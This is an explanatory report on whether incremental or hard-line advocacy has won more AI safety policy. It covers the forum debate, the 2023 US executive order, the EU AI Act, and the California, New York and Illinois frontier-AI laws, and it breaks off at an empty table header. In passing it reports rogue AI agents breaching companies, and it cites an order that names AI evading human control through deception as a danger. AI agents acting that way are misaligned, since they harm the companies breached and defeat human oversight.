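# Incremental and hard-line advocacy: which has gained more policy influence in AI safety and in other fields

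## The disagreement over strategy and how influence is judged

AI safety advocates try to get governments to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, which range from help with weapons-making to a loss of human control over very capable systems. They disagree about method. Incremental advocates ask for limited measures that can pass now, such as a duty to report safety tests or money for a government testing body, and accept compromises with the aim of building on them later. Hard-line advocates ask openly for the full policy they think necessary, such as licences for training large models, a pause or a ban, and refuse deals that fall well short of it. Campaigners on abortion, guns, farm subsidies, climate and landmines have faced the same choice, some for decades, so their record can help inform the debate.

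### The 2024 exchange

In April 2024, Trevor Levin, a grantmaker in AI policy, set out much of the argument in a short note on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI. He thought AI safety advocates relied too heavily on the idea of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can treat as serious at a given time. Bold proposals are usually said to widen that range. Levin's impression was that effective people in Washington instead look for small wins that do some good in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. He argued that policymakers are short of time and judge ideas quickly, by signs of credibility and consensus, so a radical proposal can discredit both the people who make it and their allies. He said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side, and that the best mix might include both strategies.

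One commenter, who claimed long experience in Washington, could think of nobody influential who pursued small wins, and asked for examples. The commenter said that Congress was passing fewer bills than in any modern period, and that those it did pass were big. According to the commenter, some were transformative laws such as the Affordable Care Act, and others were bills that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the periodic renewal of the Federal Aviation Administration's powers, to which legislators attach many small proposals.

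This objection is weaker than it looks, because a large bill can include a small ask (the specific thing an advocate requests of a policymaker). Someone who gets two paragraphs into a thousand-page aviation bill has asked for something small. In a post that tlevin shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a policy researcher described spending a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental agencies to track their use of flexible permits. By the researcher's account, this tedious work led to an executive order, one enacted law and several other bills. Permit rules probably attract less organised opposition than AI regulation does, so the example shows that the method can work in Washington, but not that it works for AI.

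The fullest reply came from Akash, whose 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 are described in Akash and hath's dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Akash doubted that groups seeking small wins were more effective. Akash noted that many organisations outside AI take hard-line positions and presumably gain power from their ideological purity, but thought it was unclear whether they have more influence than centrists and that the answer varies by field. In AI safety, Akash said, "pretty much no group– whether radical or centrist– has had tangible wins," and the few wins involved groups from across that spectrum.

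Levin responded by citing the farm lobby, which quietly builds relationships and gets its subsidies every year, and two AI measures, the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Levin credited both kinds of group for the EU law and was unsure which strategy deserved credit for the order, though its contents were minor compared with licensing or a pause. Two well-informed people looking at the same fifteen months or so of politics could not agree on whether there had been any wins, partly because neither had said what counts as a win and partly because the word "radical" covered too many different things.

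### What "radical" can mean

A group can be radical in its final goal, its ask, its unwillingness to compromise or its tactics, without being radical in all four. Imagine a group with the radical goal of a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far exceed people at nearly everything. Its ask is modest. It wants legislators only to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report serious safety incidents to the government within three days. But it is rigid about compromise, and would rather see the bill die than accept a longer deadline or a voluntary version. Its tactics are conventional, consisting of polite briefings and written comments, and it has never held a protest. A legislative aide who meets the group may well call it reasonable, though one who reads its website first may not.

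The definitions of incremental and hard-line advocacy above depend on what a group asks for and how it treats compromise. The imaginary group is therefore mixed, because it makes an incremental request but takes a hard line on what it refuses. Real groups can be mixed in the same way. The imaginary group's distant goal does not determine its classification, and neither would a decision to start picketing.

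Hard-line advocates, as this report uses the term, ask for what they think is necessary. They differ from people who demand more than they want in order to make a lesser demand look moderate, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A reader of *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay critical of that tactic, illustrated this with the American slogan "defund the police". Some people who used it may have been trying to widen the range of acceptable proposals. Others may have believed that policing as it stood deserved to lose its funding, and proposing a centrist reform would have misrepresented their views.

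Akash's evidence suggests that policymakers may care less about radical ideas than advocates fear. Akash asked some 20 to 40 of them what annoys them about meetings or makes a meeting feel like a waste of time. None mentioned ideas that were too radical. The nearest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why their idea was stuck, for instance because it needed a particular committee's approval. Akash concluded that advocates do damage by being ill-informed, rude or vague about what they want. The sample is informal and includes only people willing to talk. The question was also about what annoys policymakers in meetings, which can differ from what makes them quietly discount a whole movement afterwards. Akash had acknowledged elsewhere that staff are polite by profession and will not tell visitors that they made a bad impression.

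Levin accepted that competence and radicalism are separate but thought them linked in practice, because stranger proposals need better explanations and radical ones tend to require more difficult procedures. An amendment to the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind American controls on technology exports, is a modest request with a known route through Congress. A new agency to license AI training is both unfamiliar and procedurally complicated. On this view, clumsiness does more harm to an advocate making a large request than to one making a small request.

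### Four rival mechanisms

Behind the two strategies lie different accounts of how one political event leads to another.

Hard-liners usually try to gain influence by shifting the Overton window. An advocate states a position that politicians regard as unthinkable, and repetition and respectable endorsements make it familiar. People who privately agreed begin to say so, which encourages others, and proposals that go part of the way start to look moderate. Tyler Johnston offered two psychological effects in support of this mechanism in a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Levin's note, part of the running thread *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023). The first is anchoring, the well-replicated finding that a first number pulls later estimates towards it. The second is preference falsification, in which people hide views they think unacceptable until someone breaks the silence. Both effects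 are real, but anchoring experiments mostly concern estimates and prices, and a legislator weighing a ban on a technology also has to consider donors, voters and party leaders.

Commentators also disagree about whether AI advocates face a closed window. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or its extinction risks, and that policy groups waste effort on respectability because they mistake uninformed policymakers for unpersuaded ones. Alfour devised the campaign plan of ControlAI, a group that seeks to prevent superintelligence, and so has a stake in the answer. Akash's meetings in 2023 fit this account fairly well, since staff had few prior views and were eager to learn. But Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argued that this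 opening had closed because politicians now knew more about AI, thought they knew even more than they did, and associated safety with one party. If Leicht is right, the friendly reception in 2023 is poor evidence of how policymakers would respond to a bold request later.

The main mechanism behind incremental advocacy is the ratchet effect, the tendency of a small adopted measure to persist and make the next step easier. A modest rule brings an office, a budget, trained staff and a flow of information, and companies build routines around it. Removing the rule would then take a deliberate political effort, and extending it is easier because the office and routines already exist. Levin gave the example of the reporting requirements in the 2023 executive order. Government would now have an office with the legal authority to collect information about frontier models, and a later law could expand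 that office instead of creating one. Leicht, who is sceptical of small wins pursued for their own sake, agreed that governments usually find it hard to roll back as much as they pass, unless the subject has become extraordinarily politicised, an exception that could matter a great deal for AI.

An incremental strategy also needs time for small wins to build on each other. Levin thought that even someone who expected the decisive period within five years would do better by getting a little in 2024 and a little in 2026 than by holding out for everything. That might not hold with only about three years, and Levin conceded that if there is no time to build on small wins, it makes sense to take a 2% chance at the policy one thinks will work. Levin did not account for another drawback of modest requests. A legislator who hears that an annual report would deal with the danger may reasonably conclude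 that the danger is small enough for an annual report to handle.

A group poisons the well when its extreme or clumsy proposal damages the credibility of its allies. A busy official hears the proposal, associates it with a label such as "AI safety", and takes the next visitor with that label less seriously. Opponents encourage this. Levin's example was a 2023 article in *Time* magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI catastrophe, which called for an international halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as the extreme position. Sometimes this seemed to have made a milder idea look sensible, but at other times people used it to argue that nobody should listen to the "doomers". Akash counted the same article among the moves that had done good. Levin suggested separating warnings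 from demands. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023, named a danger without demanding drastic government action, and Levin thought it had helped.

Small wins can also hurt later campaigns. Leicht warned against "poisoned wins", such as safety clauses in sprawling state AI bills. If one of those laws drives even a start-up or two out of a state, opponents can blame the safety movement for the whole law, and that story will already be circulating when the next campaign begins. Incrementalists therefore can't assume that modest requests will protect them from a backlash.

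The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radical wing has on its moderate wing. Unlike a shift in the Overton window, it doesn't require the radical policy to become more acceptable. When the effect is good, officials under pressure turn to the moderates, who are easier to deal with and have a draft ready. When it is bad, it works much like poisoning the well. Johnston read the research on public opinion as leaning towards a good effect but noted contrary findings, and public support doesn't necessarily lead to votes in a legislature. MP, a LessWrong commenter unsympathetic to slowing AI down, added a condition that seems right, which is that the audience has to be able to tell the wings apart. MP thought that in AI safety, the people making the loud demands looked like the same people who were expected to make the measured ones.

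These accounts lead to different expectations about what an observer should find.

| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton window | Officials with no tie to the campaign start discussing the bold policy, and intermediate bills then gain sponsors | Only the original backers ever discuss it, or opinion had moved before the campaign began |
| Ratchet effect | The measure outlives a change of government, and later laws extend its text, budget or office | A successor repeals it, or legislators point to it as a reason to do no more |
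| Poisoning the well | Groups that never backed the extreme proposal lose meetings and sponsors after it appears | Those groups keep their access, or lose it equally in places where nobody made such a proposal |
| Radical flank effect (good version) | Moderates gain concessions when radicals are most visible, though the radical policy gains no support | Moderates do no better when radicals are active than when they are quiet |

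When an opponent quotes an extreme proposal to attack a mild bill, that is weak evidence that the proposal hurt the bill's chances. As Akash pointed out, industry has every reason to call almost any regulation extreme, and would presumably do so even if Yudkowsky had never written the article. Levin replied that this argument is too general to decide anything, since people on every side have incentives to play down the case against them. The useful evidence is what officials did after opponents made the comparison.

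### From attention to lasting law

Influence comes in stages, and people often disagree about who has it because they are looking at different stages. This report uses a six-stage scale throughout.

1. Attention: officials take meetings, hold hearings or mention the issue in speeches.
2. Changes to a text: a draft bill, order or treaty gains or loses wording because advocates asked.
3. Adoption: a legislature passes the measure, an executive issues it or states ratify it.
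4. Enforcement: an agency with staff and money applies it.
5. Changed conduct: companies or other targets behave differently from how they would have behaved.
6. Survival over time: the measure outlasts new governments, lawsuits and budget cuts.

The order is not strict. A company may change its conduct while a bill is still under debate, and a law can go unenforced for decades.

Akash's two months in Washington illustrate how far apart the first and third stages are. Staff were grateful and open-minded, and some introduced Akash to colleagues or shared work that their offices were drafting. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Perhaps four staffers both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill. Akash and hath discuss how the Overton window seemed extremely wide, yet it was very hard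 to get Congress to do anything because bills can die at many points. Judged by attention, the trip was a great success, but it did not directly lead to the adoption of any policy.

American procedure explains much of that gap. Sponsors often circulate a discussion draft, a version of a bill released for comment before it is introduced, so advocates can easily lose wording they won at that stage. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills through the filibuster, a refusal to end debate that takes 60 of the 100 senators to overcome. The president can then veto a bill that Congress has passed, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides the veto. State governors have a similar power over state bills. An executive order, a president's instruction to federal agencies based on powers the president already has, does not go through Congress, but the next president can cancel it by signing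 another order.

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, so one act of Congress can undo years of work in state capitals. Supporters of preemption can use the same large bills that Levin's first critic described, because anyone can use must-pass bills to advance small requests. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that Republicans in Congress made a last-minute attempt on 20 November 2025 to insert an AI preemption provision into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

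In this report, a tangible win is a binding or funded government measure that advocates sought and that would probably not exist in that form without them. Voluntary company promises, sympathetic speeches, and laws that advocates welcomed but never asked for do not count. The definition does not cover how much good a measure does, so people can agree on who obtained a law but disagree about whether it was worth having. Akash observed that people who think voluntary standards go a long way towards reducing AI risk will assign credit differently from people who think far more is needed.

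The hardest part of judging influence is working out what would have happened without the advocacy, or with the other strategy. Advocates' own accounts are less reliable evidence than successive drafts of a text or testimony from officials or opponents, because advocates saw their own efforts at close range and need to report successes to funders. Beyond that, one has to compare the case with similar ones, and the answer then depends on which past cases are treated as comparable. Levin asked for systematic studies because each side could otherwise keep choosing precedents that suited it.

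A campaign that stops a bill it opposes gets no tangible win under this definition because it produces no measure, but it may still have mattered a great deal. If the bill would have preempted state laws, the campaign's effect appears at the last stage of the scale, as the survival of those laws.

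## The first claimed AI wins: the 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act

When Akash said that hardly any AI safety group had a tangible win, Levin cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act. Both put fairly modest duties on frontier developers. In the three years since, politicians have kept some parts of these measures, built on others and dropped others.

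### The reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security. Its examples of such dangers were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

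Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training against intruders. They had to say who held the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main training threshold. Computing power is a convenient basis for the rule because a company knows how much it will use before training starts,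 but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until afterwards. Probably no model that existed in October 2023 had crossed the main threshold, so the duty fell on the next generation of models.

Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a release. A company could report that its model had done alarmingly well in a test of weapons knowledge and start selling it the next day. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also pointed out that the order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law written to secure the nation's defence rather than to regulate AI.

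### Who had pressed for it

The best-documented outside influence on the executive order came from RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government. Much of the evidence comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, demanding an account of its role (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing.

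Cruz wanted RAND's role to look large, while RAND had reasons to play it down. The match with the testimony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone already helping with a draft would naturally recommend what was in it. But both sides agree that RAND contributed, and Matheny had said so days before Biden signed the order. That is decent evidence of influence at the second stage, where advocates change a text.

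Cruz also said that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI risk, gave RAND $16 million for such work in 2023. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, dates $10.5 million of its giving to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. That grant came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, though the rest may have come in time.

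People with similar views also worked inside the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites documents showing that Matheny, who served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University centre that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and the article acknowledges that donors often pick people who already agree with them.

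This makes RAND's effect hard to determine. Without RAND, officials with much the same training might have written much the same duty. Either way, specialists who had spent years getting close to government deserve more credit than anyone demanding licences or a pause. Hard-liners can claim at most that they helped draw attention to AI in spring 2023, and even that is uncertain. Levin could not decide whether their best-known effort, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, had helped or hurt.

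### What the order left behind

Levin's ratchet argument relied partly on the office and its legal authority. Levin also expected the order to leave behind officials who had experience handling information about frontier models, and a general feeling that it was natural for the government to have that information.

The legal authority ended first, when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because Commerce had 90 days to set up the reporting duty, mandatory reporting can't have lasted a full year. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

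The order also became a partisan target, although it was modest and nobody had proposed a ban. In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz called the government's testing guidance "woke AI 'safety' standards" and presented the reporting duty as a step towards controlling speech. This should worry incrementalists who avoid radical requests to prevent such attacks, although an order from one party's president was always going to be more exposed than a bill with sponsors from both parties.

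The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the executive order. The Commerce Department had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, soon after Biden signed the order. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the job of testing advanced models. By autumn 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

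By then, the centre was in poor condition. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The version in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of plans to move three of its senior people there. This could mean that the experienced staff Levin hoped for had become valuable enough for the White House to want them, but it also looks a lot like the centre was losing its staff and its independence at once.

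The strongest evidence for Levin's view is a House bill that was still a discussion draft in July 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the bill would establish the centre in law, give it $100 million a year, and put it in charge of auditors for AI companies. This would expand an existing office, as the ratchet account predicts.

### The federal turn of 2026

Officials in Washington took a renewed interest in dangerous models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk, recalls that the administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos, senior officials spoke of balancing innovation and safety. They even considered requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model, much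 as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug.

By May the White House had an order ready. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign it. Trump signed a weaker order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. An earlier outline had asked companies for 90 days' access to new models before public release, according to Defense One (2026). The final order asked for 30 days and forbade agencies to impose any licensing or preclearance. This was the clearest change to a text in the episode, and it was a win for industry.

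The order shows how little the 2023 measures shaped what followed. It calls for classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones it covers, and for a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine those models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency (NSA) as the lead on both. It does not list NIST, the safety centre's parent agency, for that work, though NIST has a part in a related scheme for companies to disclose their models. The government therefore turned to an intelligence agency founded in 1952 to examine models before release, instead of enlarging the office that Levin had in mind.

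The Congressional Research Service finds that several tasks resemble ones in Biden's order, and notes that NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. Those agreements may have made early access seem normal to both companies and officials. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because a government that had just learned about Mythos would probably have asked to see such models anyway.

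Ten days after ruling out licensing, the administration imposed a restriction close to it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

This was the most forceful action the federal government had taken against an AI developer, and it did not visibly draw on the 2023 order. It relied on older legal powers that, in Bullock's view, were unsuited to AI and possibly open to legal challenge. The government also seems to have been surprised. Biden's reporting duty had specifically covered red-team results on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so if it had still been in force, Commerce should already have had Anthropic's own results on the ability that alarmed it. This is a good argument for small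 measures that survive, although the reporting duty itself did not.

In early August the White House finished its testing framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that this came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The breaches may have added urgency, but they weren't the reason for the framework, because the June order had already set a deadline of 1 August. The text was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't judge what the companies have agreed to.

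On 29 September the administration unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises by AI companies. The vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so CAISSI again did not get the lead.

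The Accord's four commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

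Safety advocates can more plausibly claim credit for the idea of auditing than for the Accord itself. An Illinois law and the draft House bill both provided for independent audits before the White House took them up. Officials may have borrowed from them, but the only evidence is the resemblance and the timing. The Accord binds nobody, so it would not be a tangible win even if the link were proven.

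New capabilities and security fears explain most of what happened in 2026. Bullock credits Mythos with shifting the Overton window, and the timing fits, since the administration that had revoked Biden's order changed course within weeks of one company's announcement. Neither patient lobbying nor bold demands had achieved that in the previous fifteen months. Advocates could, however, affect which ideas and draft texts were available when interest returned. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Whittlestone predicted that a stunning new capability or a prominent failure might revive concern, and urged advocates to have regulation ready. The draft House bill suggests that this advice was sound, since it copies some transparency rules almost word for word from a California law.

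### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use. For instance, software for sorting job applications counted as high-risk, so its maker had to meet safety requirements. A model that can write poetry, computer code and medical advice has no single intended use, so it fitted the scheme badly.

Lawmakers closed the gap in two steps. During 2022 the member governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, added provisions on general-purpose AI, and they agreed on a common position that December. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version, with separate duties for the makers of foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November, as did the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and for a few weeks it seemed that the duties might be dropped or the whole Act might fail. The December 2023 deal kept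 the duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document their work, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Levin credited a "radical" group, FLI, alongside more moderate ones. FLI had pressed the EU since 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. The Future Society, a think-tank active in Brussels, worked more quietly, through research and conversations with policymakers. The two may have helped each other through a positive radical flank effect, in which FLI's public warnings gave officials a reason to take The Future Society's meetings seriously.

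FLI's work on the Act was incremental advocacy, so the Act still does not count as a success for the hard-line approach. FLI's reputation as a radical group comes largely from its pause letter, but in Brussels it asked for an amendment to a bill that was going to pass in some form, and it accepted a result far short of a pause.

FLI published its letter in March 2023, after the Council had already brought general-purpose AI into its text, so the letter cannot have caused that first step. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, also came too late to have caused it. Early lobbying is therefore a plausible cause of the 2022 provisions, along with officials' own worry that a law about intended uses would miss the most important systems. By mid-2023 ChatGPT was so well known that the Parliament would very likely have added something about such models without any lobbying. Advocates also have a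 good claim to have helped the duties survive in November 2023, but the evidence is mostly the opinion of people in the field, and Levin, as a grantmaker, is not neutral.

The Act came into force in August 2024. Under the timetable in the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, the duties on foundation models followed a year later. The Commission gained the power to fine the companies that make these models in August 2026. The law also created an AI Office inside the Commission to oversee the rules. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*, a think-tank commentary from the time of the agreement, noted that the new office had no defined budget and warned of long court cases. It pointed to the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018 and by CEPA's count produced no serious fines before 2023. That count overlooks Luxembourg's €746 million fine against Amazon in 2021, though even that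 came three years after the law took effect. The Commission has had its power to fine AI companies for only a few months, so it is too early to tell much about how it will use it.

Lawmakers have begun to trim the Act. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal that reduces what companies must do, and they defended it as good for competitiveness, according to GRIP's *EU co-legislators reach provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower definition of the safety components that count as high-risk, but also a shorter grace period for labelling AI-generated content, ending on 2 December 2026. The changes leave the systemic-risk duties, which matter most to people worried about catastrophe, largely unchanged.

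### Positions on the scale

| Measure | Furthest stage reached | Position in late 2026 | Tangible win for advocates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Order 14110 | Enforcement, for under a year | Gone since January 2025 | Probably, but it did not last |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI and CAISSI | Survival over time, in weakened form | Small, with growing White House control | Possibly |
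| June 2026 order on early access | Adoption | In force, but voluntary for companies | No |
| Export-control order on Anthropic | Changed conduct | Rested on older powers not designed for AI | No |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Attention and company promises | First deadlines at the end of December | No |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Enforcement powers, since August 2026 | In force | Probably |

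The two measures that probably count as wins were similar in ambition but had very different fates, mainly because of their legal form. A president ended the American duty with one signature, but the European duties can be weakened only if the Commission proposes an amendment and the Parliament and a large majority of governments agree to it. A hard-line demand would have been just as easy to revoke if Biden had put it in an executive order. Whether a first step lasts therefore seems to depend less on how small it is than on how many people must agree to undo it.

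## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the weaker laws that followed

State laws are harder to undo than executive orders. The most ambitious attempt to pass a state law on AI safety began in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill called SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, publish a safety protocol, and make sure it could promptly shut down the model and every copy under its control. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable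 care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Most of the bill concerned documents and procedures. But under the duty of care and the release ban, the state's attorney general could have sued a company for misjudging how dangerous its model was, even if the company had published everything on time.

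Supporters called SB 1047 moderate, and Wiener presented it as a light-touch measure that mostly held companies to safety tests they had already promised to run. Opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that its liability rules would stifle small companies. Some also said that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, a claim that Transformer's September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. The bill was moderate compared with a pause or a licensing scheme, but not compared with the AI laws that American states had passed.

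It also wasn't hard-line advocacy as defined here, because Wiener kept accepting compromises. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and softened the legal standard for developers. Even so, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

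Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the later bill, he accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He also objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

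### The working group and SB 53

Newsom announced a working group of experts in his veto message, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, called for disclosure of how companies manage serious risks, a system of incident reports, stronger whistleblower protection and outside checks on companies' claims. Transformer noted the irony that these recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

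Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly later added the transparency duties that became its core. Wiener said he wanted to turn the group's recommendations into law.

The bill was strongest in July, and legislators quickly weakened it after that. By 5 September they had removed independent audits, which would not have started until 2030. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July draft had required companies to report thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The final version requires a report only if a theft causes death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis of FLI told the San Francisco Public Press that the theft alone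 should alarm the authorities, because it makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards.

It is unclear who asked for each cut. Wiener's spokesperson said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but his staff would not explain individual edits. Legislators did make the bill stricter in one way, lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50 after an Assembly member questioned the figure.

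Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not set how safe a model has to be. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

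SB 53 meets this report's definition of a tangible win. It is binding, and the official analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The bill probably would not exist in that form without them and Wiener. FLI, despite its pause letter, also registered support. Akash's remark that hardly any AI safety group had a tangible win was reasonable in April 2024 but was out of date within eighteen months.

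### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, went through a similar process. Its first version, from March 2025, required yearly audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that the legislature passed in June dropped both but still banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

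Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In December she sent back a draft that replaced the whole text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. AI companies had been urging her to follow California's law.

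The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an order aimed at curbing state AI laws. She signed the amendments in March 2026. The final act has no release ban, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office, funded by the companies, that can write further rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

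Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire independent auditors every year. MeriTalk SLG reported that the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. As of early December 2026, the act is not yet in force. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

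| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Illinois act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
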